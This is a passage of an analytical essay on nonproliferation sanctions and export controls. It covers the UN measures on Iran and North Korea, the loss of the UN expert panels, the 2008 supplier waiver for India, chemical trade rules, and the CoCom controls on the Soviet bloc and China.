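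The argument about standing has some support from 2020, when the United States tried to trigger snapback two years after leaving the deal. Most Council members, including Britain and France, refused to recognise the attempt because the United States was no longer a participant. But the Europeans never left the deal, and the clause does not require a complaining state to have met all its own commitments, so their reading fits the text better. If a participant lost its rights whenever another accused it of a breach, nobody could have used the clause at all.

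No court is hearing the dispute, and the Council cannot settle it while its permanent members disagree. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) describes how the dispute extended to the agenda. In March 2026 Russia forced a vote on whether a meeting about the Iran committee could be held under its usual heading. Russia lost by eleven votes to two, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining, and could not use its veto because the question was procedural.

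### The Iran sanctions in 2026

The snapback clause restored the sanctions without Russian or Chinese consent, but the committee still adopts decisions only if no member objects. Russia and China have objected to almost everything. In the nine months to June 2026 the committee held no meetings, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026). It did not approve an American update to the sanctions list, any of the eight experts whom the UN Secretariat had proposed, or a report on its own inactivity. Without an agreed update, the list cannot cover a front company that an Iranian buyer set up last year.

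The panel's mandate ran out in September 2026, when Russia and China vetoed an American draft to extend it for a year. Eleven Security Council members had voted in favour. The panel's experts had never started work. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reports that Britain's ambassador insisted the sanctions still bound every UN member.

It is hard to establish how many governments act on that. The European Union reinstated its measures within two days of snapback. In June 2026 eight states, including Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, called for full implementation, according to Arab News' *Arab, Western powers sound alarm over Iran nuclear stockpile* (2026). The Emirates' support matters more than most because its ports are close to Iran and re-export many goods. The G7 group of large economies repeated its commitment in November, according to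 Sputnik's *G7 Countries Call on Iran to Resume Cooperation With IAEA* (2026).

These are only promises. The thirteen requests for exemptions from the asset freeze that the committee received by June are slightly better evidence, because a government has no reason to ask for an exemption unless it believes that the freeze applies. The committee did not object to any of them. Each time, Russia and China wrote to say that they did not recognise the committee or consider themselves bound.

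The United States accuses Russia of acting accordingly. The US ambassador said in October that Russia had transferred fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles to Iran in late 2025 (The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026)). An editorial from the American state broadcaster VOA says Russia also transferred attack helicopters in January 2026, which would breach Resolution 1929. These claims come from a government that has been at war with Iran since February, and the panel that might have checked them does not exist.

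The war also makes the effect of the UN sanctions almost impossible to measure. Iran has effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz and the United States has blockaded Iranian ports, so a fall in Iranian imports would be little evidence that the sanctions work. The sanctions have not achieved their immediate aim of a verified halt to enrichment. At the last count, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade (NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring*). By November 2026, inspectors had been unable to account for this stock for about eighteen months. Their only on-site work since February had been at the Bushehr power plant, according to a statement by four Western governments in Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*. The day before that statement,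 Iran, Russia and China declared that full inspections could resume only when the attacks and threats stopped.

### North Korea and the tightening up to 2017

North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested its first nuclear device in October 2006. The Council responded to that test and to later tests and missile launches with successively harsher resolutions. The table shows the main additions.

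| Resolution | What it added |
|---|---|
| 1718 (2006) | Ban on heavy weapons, listed nuclear and missile goods, and luxury goods; a sanctions committee |
| 1874 (2009) | Ban on all North Korean arms exports; a panel of experts |
| 2270 (March 2016) | Inspection of all cargo to and from North Korea |
| 2321 (November 2016) | A cap on coal exports |
| 2371 (August 2017) | Ban on exports of coal, iron and seafood |
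| 2375 (September 2017) | Ban on textile exports; a limit on refined oil; no new work permits for North Koreans |
| 2397 (December 2017) | Refined oil cut to 500,000 barrels a year; ban on industrial machinery; workers abroad sent home by the end of 2019 |

Over these eleven years, the Council's aim widened from denying North Korea the parts for a weapon to cutting off the country's income. Officials could enforce the early measures by watching a fairly short list of goods. By the end of 2017, the sanctions also applied to fishing companies and building sites abroad. The wider ban was easier to apply at a border, but it gave many more people a reason to break it.

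The wider ban sharply reduced recorded trade for a short time. China's customs service reported that imports from North Korea fell by more than 80 per cent in 2018. China buys most of North Korea's exports, so the fall shows that a country-specific regime can have a large effect when the target's main trading partner enforces it, but would have little if that partner stopped. In May 2022, after further missile tests, Russia and China vetoed new sanctions on North Korea for the first time.

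### What the North Korea panel found

The panel's reports described evasion methods that follow fairly directly from a ban on one country's trade. Tankers transferred oil from ship to ship at sea so that no foreign port would record a delivery to North Korea. Crews switched off tracking transponders or broadcast another vessel's identity. Traders sold coal with papers that gave a false origin. In each case the goods were ordinary, and the traders had to hide only the connection with North Korea.

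Some of North Korea's income involved no cargo, so customs inspections could not stop it. In its last report, in March 2024, the panel said it was investigating 58 suspected North Korean cyberattacks on cryptocurrency firms between 2017 and 2023, worth about $3 billion in total, or more than $400 million a year on average.

According to Kenyon's critical commentary *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran* (2026), the same report documented several Russian violations and noted that Russia had stopped publishing its trade data in April 2022. Later in the month the report came out, Russia vetoed the panel's renewal, while China abstained. The panel closed at the end of April after about fourteen years of monitoring. Russia said that the sanctions were out of date and had asked for an expiry date on them. The United States and Britain said that Russia was receiving North Korean missiles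 for its war in Ukraine and did not want experts to report it. The timing supports their explanation, though Russia may have had both motives.

### A monitoring team without Russia and China

In October 2024 eleven governments set up a replacement, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT). Its members are the United States, South Korea, Japan, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (September 2026) covers the workers who should have been sent home seven years ago under Resolution 2397.

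The team estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans are working in at least 17 countries, with nearly all the workers in China and Russia, and that they earned their government $450 million to $800 million in 2025. The government takes 80 to 90 per cent of their wages. China sent 10,000 to 20,000 workers home between 2023 and 2025, but about 10,000 new workers had arrived by January 2026. The team says that Russia disguises many of its workers as students on study visas, and that some of them build military drones in Tatarstan.

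The team draws on its members' intelligence and on open sources, and it concedes it cannot check every media report it uses. Before publishing, it told 35 governments its findings and gave them a chance to respond. Its highest estimate of the number of workers is still nearly three times its lowest, and its income figures need explaining. At the team's average of $7,500 a year, the workers in Russia would produce only about a quarter of the total income. Workers elsewhere would then have to earn more on average than those in Russia, although the team also says wages in Russia can be five times those in China. Computer specialists, who can earn $10,000 a month, may account for the difference.

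The UN panel had a standing that the team cannot match. Its eight experts included a Russian and a Chinese national, so neither country could easily call its findings Western propaganda. North Korea now routinely dismisses the team's findings that way. In September its foreign ministry called the team's report illegal and said that the country's labour exchanges were based on legitimate agreements with other countries (The Korea Times' *N. Korea denounces sanctions report as 'illegal,' calls overseas labor 'legitimate'* (2026)). The team's members partly concede the panel's advantage. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team*, they ask the Council to bring back the old panel.

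The Council still receives evidence of violations without the panel. In the spring of 2026 James Byrne of the Open Source Centre, a research group, showed it satellite images of ships loading banned cargo in North Korea. The Greek newspaper Ta Nea reported that he called this a continuing pattern of violations. At that meeting the United States asked for stricter enforcement, while Russia and China asked for looser sanctions. Governments can still act on such evidence on their own. By late October the United States, Australia and the European Union had announced new sanctions over North Korean cyber activity and workers abroad, according to Yonhap's *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). But they cannot add a name to the UN list on their own, and a UN listing would oblige China and Russia to freeze the listed party's accounts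 too.

The United States now wants a similar body for Iran. Its ambassador said in October that Washington would form a panel and invite others to join, but did not explain how it would work (JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel*).

### What happens when the Council cannot agree

A veto only stops the Council from acting, so its effect depends on what happens if the Council does nothing. The rules for this differ between the two regimes and from one decision to another, which explains how both countries can be under binding sanctions that no UN experts monitor.

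| Decision | Result if the Council or committee does not agree | Who benefits from a deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| Ending sanctions that have no expiry date | Sanctions continue | States that want sanctions |
| Continuing relief for Iran after a snapback notice | Sanctions return | States that want sanctions |
| Renewing a panel of experts | Panel closes | States that oppose monitoring |
| Adding a name to a sanctions list | List stays as it is | The company or person not yet listed |

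Resolution 2231 protected the sanctions against a future veto but did not protect the bodies that make sanctions useful. It could have provided for a panel that continued until the Council voted to close it, though Russia and China might not have accepted that in 2015.

Deadlock over one country can also spread to the Council's other work. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, told Massoud that Russia was retaliating against the rest of the Council for restoring the Iran sanctions. If he is right, the 1540 Committee's vacant chair was one consequence of using snapback.

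Agreement among the permanent members of the Security Council also does not last forever. Russia and China supported the sanctions on both countries while they saw a nuclear-armed Iran or North Korea as a shared problem. Russia has since found a use for both governments as arms suppliers for its war in Ukraine, and a rule that names a country gives that country's friends a specific government to defend. Resolution 1540 has survived the same rivalry better, partly because it does not single out any country.

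### Do sanctions stop weapons programmes?

Judged simply by whether they stopped the two countries' nuclear programs, UN sanctions have a poor record. North Korea tested six nuclear devices between 2006 and 2017, five of them while under UN sanctions, and in 2026 the UN's political affairs chief told the Security Council that the country was expanding production of fissile material. Iran had a few hundred centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, when the Council first sanctioned it, and had installed about 19,000 by the time of the 2015 deal.

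Nicholas Miller, a political scientist, argues that this test misses the cases where sanctions work. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), he studied a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new data set of American non-proliferation sanctions, and the histories of the South Korean and Taiwanese weapons programmes. He found that sanctions had mostly failed to stop programmes already under way. But after the United States made the threat of sanctions credible by writing it into law in the late 1970s, states that depended heavily on the United States were less likely to start a programme.

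Miller argues that the countries under sanctions are a poor sample of the countries that sanctions affect, because those with the most to lose tend to give up their weapons plans before sanctions are imposed. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that ten governments consider building a bomb. Eight of them need American trade or protection, expect to lose it and drop the idea. The other two have little to lose and go ahead, so the United States sanctions them, and neither gives up. Anyone who counts only imposed sanctions will find two failures out of two, although the threat worked in eight cases out of ten.

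He cannot fully separate the effect of feared sanctions from the effect of American protection. States that depend on the United States for their security are often its allies, and allies under its protection have less need of their own bomb. South Korea, for example, gave up the purchase of a French reprocessing plant in 1976 under heavy American pressure, which put both its nuclear loans and its alliance at risk.

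Miller's findings also concern American threats rather than UN sanctions. The 1976 and 1977 laws that he treats as the turning point named no country. They threatened to cut off aid to any state that traded in enrichment or reprocessing technology without accepting certain safeguards. His result is therefore better evidence for a general rule with specified punishments than for singling out countries from the start.

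The physicist R. Scott Kemp doubts that denying states technology can do much to prevent proliferation. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he reviewed the history of national centrifuge programmes and concluded that many states could build a basic machine with their own engineers. Export controls concentrate on the materials and machine tools used in advanced designs. A government can avoid them by choosing a less efficient mid-twentieth-century design and making the parts in an ordinary workshop. It will need more machines to produce the same amount of enriched uranium, but a weapons programme doesn't have to be profitable. Kemp thinks the main constraints are a government's willingness to try and its ability to organise the work.

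Libya's experience fits this view. It bought designs and components for thousands of centrifuges from the Khan network but never managed to run a working plant, so access to goods was not its main problem. North Korea's first plutonium came from a small reactor that it built largely by itself. Iran fits Kemp's argument less well, since its programme began with Khan's designs and kept buying foreign materials for years. Controls did not stop the programme but may have slowed it, and delay has value if diplomats use the time. Kemp's argument also applies better to centrifuges than to guided missiles or combat aircraft, which are much harder to make from scratch.

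Miller and Kemp disagree less than their titles suggest. Miller's data concern the decision to start a programme, while Kemp's history concerns a state's ability to finish one, and both expect sanctions to do little against a determined government with a programme under way. If they are right, sanctions help mostly by deterring governments that expect to lose their trade and protection, before the Council names any country. The loss of the UN panels may then matter less to deterrence than it first appears, because the United States can carry out its own threats without the Council's permission. The loss matters more for a government that has already started a programme and might bargain. Such a government needs to believe that compliance will bring relief, but Washington abandoned the 2015 deal with Iran while inspectors were still reporting that Iran had kept to its limits.

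## Trade rules that depend on treaty status, and the nuclear exemption for India

A government under sanctions has to guess whether compliance will bring relief. Status-based rules are more predictable because suppliers announce in advance which treaty or inspections a buyer must accept. In principle, any government that accepts them can buy, and no Security Council member can veto its return to the market. Nuclear and chemical suppliers have both used such rules for decades. In 2008, however, the nuclear suppliers exempted India from their main condition, which India had no intention of meeting.

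### The treaty's two classes and the suppliers' condition

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China meet that definition, and no other country ever can. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, according to The Astana Times' *NPT Nuclear Talks Enter Final Stretch in New York* (2026), members keep the right to develop peaceful nuclear energy under safeguards and commit to pursuing disarmament.

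Joining the treaty therefore requires some states to give up much more than others. A state with no weapons programme gives up little. Kazakhstan gave up the world's fourth-largest nuclear arsenal, which it had inherited from the Soviet Union, and South Africa dismantled six bombs before it joined in 1991. India first tested a nuclear device in 1974, seven years too late to count as a nuclear-weapon state, so it could join only by disarming. India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined.

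India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* describes the Nuclear Suppliers Group as a direct American response to that test. The United States stopped its own nuclear exports to India a few years later and pressed other governments to do the same. The group's first guidelines, published in 1978, required safeguards on whatever a member exported but not on the rest of the buyer's nuclear industry, so a government could let inspectors into an imported reactor while making plutonium for weapons in one it had built itself.

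The members closed that gap in 1992 by agreeing not to supply any state outside the five with goods on their "trigger list" unless it had accepted safeguards on all its nuclear activities. The list covers items made especially for nuclear use, which an earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service report summarises as nuclear material, reactors, the plants that make and reprocess fuel, and the associated technology. The members made exceptions for supplies essential to the safe running of an existing plant under safeguards, and for contracts that predated the rule or the supplier's membership. Russia used the safety exception to justify selling fuel for India's Tarapur reactors in 2001, although most other members objected.

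Countries outside the suppliers' group soon endorsed its main condition too. When members of the treaty extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, they also agreed that new nuclear supply should require safeguards on all of the recipient's nuclear activities and a binding promise not to acquire weapons.

Some evidence suggests that the condition changed behaviour. Argentina and Brazil had both run enrichment plants without full inspection. In 1990 Germany, an important reactor supplier to both, announced that it would insist on safeguards on all their nuclear activities, and in 1991 they accepted them. But both countries had returned to civilian rule in the 1980s and were ending a long rivalry, so German pressure was probably not the main cause.

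### Chemical trade and the price of staying outside

The Chemical Weapons Convention puts its trade condition in the treaty itself. It sorts dangerous chemicals into three schedules, roughly by how much legitimate use they have in industry.

| Schedule | Example | Sales to a state outside the convention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | Prohibited since the convention took effect in April 1997 |
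| 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both inks and mustard gas | Prohibited since April 2000 |
| 3 | Phosgene, a poison gas that plastics makers use in bulk | Permitted if the buyer's government certifies the end use |

The three-year delay for Schedule 2 gave governments time to join before their factories lost suppliers and customers. In 1997 the American chemical industry's trade association told the US Senate that staying out of the convention could cost the industry up to $600 million a year in exports. The Senate approved the convention five days before it took effect.

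Membership rose from 87 states at that point to about 140 by the end of 2000, and is now 193. The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, which has no similar ban on trade with outsiders, has fewer members even though it is 22 years older. This comparison suggests that the trade rule increased membership, but the chemical treaty also has a permanent organisation, which the biological treaty lacks, that sends staff to persuade and help governments. Many of the later members were small countries that traded few scheduled chemicals. Syria joined in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus.

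The trade limits seem to have worked mainly on states that had a chemical industry to protect and no strong military reason to stay out. They did not lead Egypt, Israel or North Korea to join. They also apply to Taiwan, which has a large chemical industry. Any state can escape the limits by joining the treaty, but Taiwan cannot join because most governments do not recognise it as a state.

Some suppliers restrict trade more than the convention requires. Australia brought a group of exporting governments together in 1985, after Iraq had bought ingredients for chemical weapons through ordinary trade and used the weapons against Iran. Members of the Australia Group now require export licences for a common list of chemicals, biological agents and production equipment. They may refuse a sale even to a state that belongs to the convention and has admitted its inspectors. Critics say this breaks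 the bargain, because members of the convention agreed not to maintain restrictions on one another that are incompatible with its obligations. In 1992 the group promised to review its controls for the benefit of states that fully complied with the convention, but its members have kept the common list. They argue that a treaty member can also cheat, and that a supplier has its own duty not to help anyone make chemical weapons.

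### What the suppliers waived for India

In July 2005 President George W. Bush promised to work for full civil nuclear cooperation with India. He needed Congress to change American law and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which works by consensus, to agree. The group agreed on 6 September 2008. *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008) lets members sell India trigger-list items without requiring safeguards on all its nuclear activities. It also exempts India from the parts of the dual-use guidelines under which licensing officers consider a buyer's treaty membership and uninspected facilities.

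The members kept some limits. Exports must go to safeguarded civilian facilities, and members must still show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. They must also tell one another about the trigger-list transfers they approve.

India did not have to open its weapons complex to inspectors, because under its separation plan it decided which facilities to call civilian, and only those came under inspection. The IAEA (2008) explained to its governing board that the safeguards agreement followed an older model covering specified facilities and materials, whereas the treaty's non-nuclear-weapon members accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities and materials. The suppliers' statement lists the steps that India had "voluntarily taken", some of which added much more than others.

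| India's commitment | What it added |
|---|---|
| Separate civilian from military facilities and put the civilian ones under safeguards | New inspections, at sites that India selected |
| Sign an additional protocol for its civilian facilities | More information for the IAEA, but nothing about military sites |
| Withhold enrichment and reprocessing technology from states without it | A public pledge to continue existing policy |
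| Run an effective national export control system | Little in law, since Resolution 1540 already required one |
| Follow the group's guidelines and control lists | A new duty, without a vote on later changes |
| Continue its moratorium on nuclear tests | A pledge that India had already made after its 1998 tests |
| Work towards a treaty ending production of fissile material for weapons | No limit on production in the meantime |

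### The case for the exemption and the case against it

Supporters of the exemption pointed out that 34 years of restrictions had not disarmed India and were unlikely to. If India was going to keep its weapons, they argued, it was better to have inspectors at some of its reactors than at hardly any. The separation plan committed India to place at least eight more power reactors under safeguards by 2014, according to the Arms Control Association. India also had a better record than Pakistan of keeping its nuclear technology to itself, and its adherence to the guidelines would bind a potential rival seller to the suppliers' rules. Supporters also cited India's energy needs, which the suppliers' statement mentions.

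Opponents worried that importing fuel would free India's own uranium for weapons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country mines 300 tonnes of uranium a year and its power stations need 250, leaving 50 for making plutonium. If it can import all the fuel for those power stations, the full 300 tonnes becomes available to the military. Inspectors would find no violation, because every imported tonne would go to an inspected reactor. India might not use the extra uranium this way, but the suppliers' terms don't forbid it.

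Their other objection concerned the states that had fully met the condition for nuclear trade. South Africa had dismantled its bombs, and Brazil and Argentina had opened all their nuclear plants to inspection, partly because they understood that trade required it. India received most of the same trade while keeping its arsenal. The exemption also contradicted what the treaty's members had agreed in 1995. A large country with powerful supporters could apparently wait until suppliers changed the condition, which weakens other countries' incentive to meet it.

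Another dispute concerned what would happen if India tested again. Under the statement, if a member thinks circumstances require it, the governments must meet and then follow their ordinary procedure for serious violations. That procedure can end in a halt to supplies, but the halt is not automatic. The Arms Control Association argued at the time that responsible suppliers would not feel obliged to honour earlier promises of fuel if India tested for any reason. This was a forecast, and a supplier with reactors to sell might have decided otherwise. India has not tested since, so it is not known how suppliers would respond.

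The exemption brought American companies much less business than either side had expected. India set aside two sites for them, one in Gujarat and one in Andhra Pradesh, but a 2010 Indian law made equipment suppliers liable for accidents on terms that foreign companies would not accept. India replaced that law in December 2025. ETV Bharat's *US Energy Official Briefs Nuclear Industry Delegation Ahead Of India Visit* (2026) describes twenty American executives leaving for India in May 2026 to look for projects. India had 8.78 gigawatts of nuclear capacity and was aiming for 100 by 2047, according to ETV Bharat's *Strong Supply Chains, Talent Make India Perfect Partner For US* (2026). The exemption did allow foreign uranium to reach India's inspected reactors, but the 2010 liability law was a bigger obstacle to reactor sales than India's treaty status.

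### How Pakistan and China responded

Pakistan warned before the vote that the arrangement could feed an arms race in South Asia, and it asked for the same terms. It has argued since then that exemptions should depend on published criteria that any state outside the treaty could try to meet. The suppliers never offered it a waiver. The Khan network's sales were an obvious reason, and Pakistan was also much less valuable as a market or strategic partner.

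China had reservations about the exemption for India in 2008 but did not block the consensus. In 2010 it confirmed plans to build two more power reactors in Pakistan, at Chashma, where it had already built one and was finishing another. China had joined the suppliers' group only in 2004, and it said that an earlier agreement with Pakistan covered the new reactors under the exception for old contracts. The United States disputed this, but the group could not compel a member to change its interpretation. Later Chinese sales of larger reactors at Karachi were even harder to justify on those grounds. The IAEA inspects these plants, just as it inspects India's imported ones. In practice, Pakistan can now buy reactors from China without accepting safeguards on all its nuclear facilities, even though the group has exempted only India from that requirement.

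India wanted a vote in the Nuclear Suppliers Group as well as a waiver, so it applied to join in 2016. Pakistan applied within days. China insisted that members must belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, or at least that the group should first agree on criteria for all countries outside the treaty, and any member can block an application. India has since joined three supplier groups that China does not belong to, including the Australia Group, but its application to the Nuclear Suppliers Group is still pending. Slovakia reaffirmed its "constructive approach" to India's membership in June 2026, according to India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms*, but India still needs China's consent.

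China thus demands equal treatment based on treaty status when India applies to join the group, but relies on an exception when it sells to Pakistan. This position has a legal logic, since the group's rules recognise both treaty conditions and old contracts as grounds. It also suits China's rivalry with India and its alliance with Pakistan.

### The complaint in its holders' own terms

China has since taken a broader complaint to the UN General Assembly. In 2021 it proposed a resolution on the peaceful use of technology, which *UN General Assembly panel adopts China's draft arms-control resolution* (Zhang, 2021) describes as its first arms-control proposal there in thirty years. Pakistan co-sponsored the third version, *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (UN General Assembly, 2024). The resolution accepts that governments must prevent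 proliferation, but says that all states have an equal right to materials, equipment and technology for peaceful purposes. It objects to "undue and increasing restrictions" on exports, especially to developing countries, and opposes states imposing their own coercive measures through supplier groups. It favours "multilaterally negotiated, universal, comprehensive and non-discriminatory agreements" instead.

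The resolution also asks states not to maintain restrictions incompatible with the obligations they have undertaken, in wording that closely follows the Chemical Weapons Convention. Like other General Assembly resolutions of this kind, it is not binding. The first two results below come from a United Nations press release and the UN General Assembly voting record. The First Committee, where all UN members discuss disarmament, votes before the full Assembly.

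| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, November 2021 | 75 | 55 | 43 |
| General Assembly, December 2021 | 78 | 53 | 32 |
| First Committee, November 2024 | 102 | 53 | 25 |

Support in the First Committee grew by 27 states in three years, while the opposition hardly changed. Of the 53 states that voted against the 2024 text, 40 belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. But six other members, including China, Russia, Brazil and South Africa, voted for it, so the suppliers are also divided. Only 87 states supported keeping the paragraph that criticises export restrictions, which suggests that some governments liked the general principle more than the criticism. India voted against that paragraph and abstained on the resolution as a whole. It was once a leading critic of supplier groups, but by 2024 it had an exemption from the rules of one and belonged to three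 others.

The committee approved a fourth version at the end of October 2026, the Chinese business news outlet Yicai reported. China had also raised the matter in the Security Council that year, at the 16 March briefing on Resolution 1540. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, praised the 1540 Committee's work and urged states to strengthen their own controls, but opposed the abuse of export controls in the name of national security or non-proliferation (People's Daily Online's *China calls for global cooperation on non-proliferation* (2026)). He accepted that every state should have export controls and objected only to how some governments use them.

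### What the suppliers answer

The supplier governments reply that their conditions make nuclear trade possible. Few parliaments would let a company sell a reactor abroad if nobody could check where the plutonium went. Each diversion also makes later sales harder, as when Canada and the United States cut off nuclear supplies to India after 1974. On this view, inspections protect honest buyers as much as sellers. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids members to supply nuclear material or equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state without safeguards, so buyers cannot easily claim a right to uninspected trade.

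The suppliers also point out that Resolution 1540 requires every state to have export controls. *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says much the same and welcomes the resolution. This rebuts objections to licensing itself, but not the narrower complaint about unequal treatment, because a country could meet this requirement with a licensing law that treated all buyers alike.

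The argument about protecting trade is similarly limited, because it justifies a condition that suppliers apply to everyone, and the 2008 decision exempted India from that condition. If India's conduct was good enough without full safeguards, other states can reasonably ask for a standard of conduct by which they could also be judged, but the suppliers have never published one.

### Does resentment lower compliance?

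No member has left the treaty since the 2008 exemption, though some should have if unfairness made states abandon their obligations. North Korea, the only state to announce its withdrawal, did so five years before the exemption. Critics of supplier groups have also taken part in reporting under Resolution 1540. Only eight UN members have never sent the committee a first report, so at least 94 of the 102 states that backed China's text in 2024 have sent one, although a report can contain little detail. China also held four training courses for officials from Asia and the Pacific between 2015 and 2024. These facts make a general revolt unlikely, but they don't measure how hard customs officers work, and a resentful government might enforce less without announcing it.

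The treaty's review conference in the spring of 2026 ended after four weeks without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. This is not necessarily stronger evidence that resentment does damage. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the conference president, Do Hung Viet, gave a sentence about Iran as a very important reason for the failure. The sentence said that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. That duty applies to every non-nuclear-weapon member, but the United States insisted on naming Iran, and Iran refused to accept it. Iran also wanted the conference to condemn American and Israeli attacks on safeguarded nuclear facilities.

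The sentence was already weaker than an earlier draft, which had referred to Iran's "non-compliance" with its obligations. Negotiators removed that reference and their concerns about North Korea, but the talks still failed, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, Goodman (2026) attributes the failure to a single regional issue, as in 2015 and 2022, and concludes that review conferences should not focus on such issues. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) describes a wider failure, in which several countries were ready to hinder agreement and the five recognised nuclear powers resisted serious talk of disarmament. Viet said that more than one section of the draft was in difficulty, which partly supports Chatham House's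 explanation. Neither explanation makes export controls the main cause. The conference shows that naming a country can prevent consensus among the members of a nearly universal treaty, but it provides little evidence about whether unequal trade rules make states comply less. The members restated their general support for the treaty even as the talks failed, and Panda calls it "not broken, but bent" in *What Did the NPT Review Conference Achieve?* (Panda, Reif and colleagues, 2026).

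The clearest effect of perceived unfairness is that governments refuse new duties. Brazil has declined to accept the IAEA's additional protocol, arguing that the nuclear powers should first make progress on disarmament. Egypt has refused both the protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention while Israel stays outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Since 2009 Pakistan has held up negotiations on a treaty to end the production of fissile material for weapons, in a UN forum where any member can block them. It has cited the Indian exemption as one reason, but it also fears that a cut-off would lock in India's larger stock of material, so it might have objected anyway. India had promised to work for such a ban as one of seven commitments it made in return for the exemption, but formal negotiations have yet to begin.

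## Allied export controls on rival states, from CoCom to Russia since 2022

A government can refuse to supply a rival without a treaty or a Security Council vote, but the refusal has little effect if the rival can buy the same goods elsewhere. The United States and its allies therefore coordinated their export controls against the Soviet bloc for more than forty years, and a similar coalition has done the same against Russia since 2022. These controls target named states and bind only the governments that agree to apply them.

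### How CoCom worked

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, known as CoCom, formed in November 1949 and began work in Paris in January 1950. It started with seven members, including the United States, Britain and France. West Germany joined within months and Japan in 1953. According to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a chapter of a 1979 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, CoCom was not based on a treaty and had no enforcement power. Members agreed on control lists unanimously and applied them through their own licensing laws.

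CoCom's lists covered weapons, nuclear items and industrial goods with possible military uses. Members argued mostly about the industrial goods. They embargoed the most sensitive ones, set quotas for others, and allowed sales of the rest if the seller's government monitored the end use and told the committee. A company that wanted to sell an embargoed item could ask its government to seek an exception. The members considered these requests every week, and any member could veto a request.

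At first, American aid helped keep the allies in CoCom. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe about $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe was about $1.8 billion. In a 1951 law, the United States threatened to cut off aid to countries that sold forbidden goods to the Soviet bloc, but it never did so. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. The allies stayed in CoCom anyway but wanted a shorter embargo list, which shrank from an estimated 285 items in January 1952 to 118 in July 1958.

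Although the United States was CoCom's strictest member, it made about half of all requests for exceptions in the 1970s, probably because its companies led the world in computers. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. Sweden and Switzerland, which also made some of the listed goods, never joined. They cooperated informally, but CoCom could not rely on their cooperation.

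### Why the stricter list for China collapsed

During the Korean War, in which Chinese troops fought American and allied forces, CoCom's members set up a separate China Committee to run a tighter embargo on China than on the Soviet Union. Diplomats called the gap between the two embargoes the "China differential". It widened in August 1954, when the allies cut the Soviet embargo list from about 265 items to 170 without making the same cuts for China.

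China and the Soviet Union were allies and traded with each other, so a machine that a British firm lawfully sold to the Soviet Union could end up in China. British officials made this point to the Americans, according to CIA's *British Considerations of the Reduction of East-West Trade Controls*, and added that they could no longer defend the stricter controls on China in Parliament. *Trade with China*, a newspaper report of May 1957, says the British government thought it "farcical" to allow goods to go to Russia but not to China. Western exporters lost orders because of the extra controls, and China could probably get many of the goods anyway.

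Exceptions were already weakening the China list before it was abolished. Kalijarvi's *Memorandum From the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Economic Affairs*, an American paper, puts the exceptions presented for embargoed goods at $3 million in 1954, $10 million in 1955 and more than $79 million in 1956. Britain used the exceptions procedure for China only to sell goods the Soviet bloc could already buy, as a minister explained in Hansard's *Trade with Russia and China*.

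Britain had said it might drop the extra controls on China without its allies, but the Americans doubted it would take such an extreme step (CIA's *Summary Report and Recommendations*). On 30 May 1957, after three weeks of talks in the China Committee, Foreign Secretary Selwyn Lloyd announced that Britain would apply the same lists to China as to the Soviet bloc. He expected most of the other governments to follow, according to Hansard (1957), the record of parliamentary debates. The differential ended that year, but the allies kept their embargo on goods barred to both China and the Soviet bloc.

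The United States kept its own total embargo on China until 1971, which kept American companies out of a market their competitors could enter. CoCom's members tried a smaller differential in the late 1960s, simplifying licensing for 42 items going to the Soviet Union but not to China. By March 1975, only computers remained of the 42 items. Gong (2025) argues in *Computers for China* that the allies' competition for Chinese orders helped dismantle the controls, because each government needed the others' consent before its companies could sell.

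The China list failed in 1957, but the allies' embargo on the Soviet bloc lasted until 1994, so a coalition of suppliers can hold together for decades. The China list was particularly vulnerable because it depended on denying China goods that the same suppliers were selling to its ally, the Soviet Union.

### Toshiba, Kongsberg and the submarine propellers

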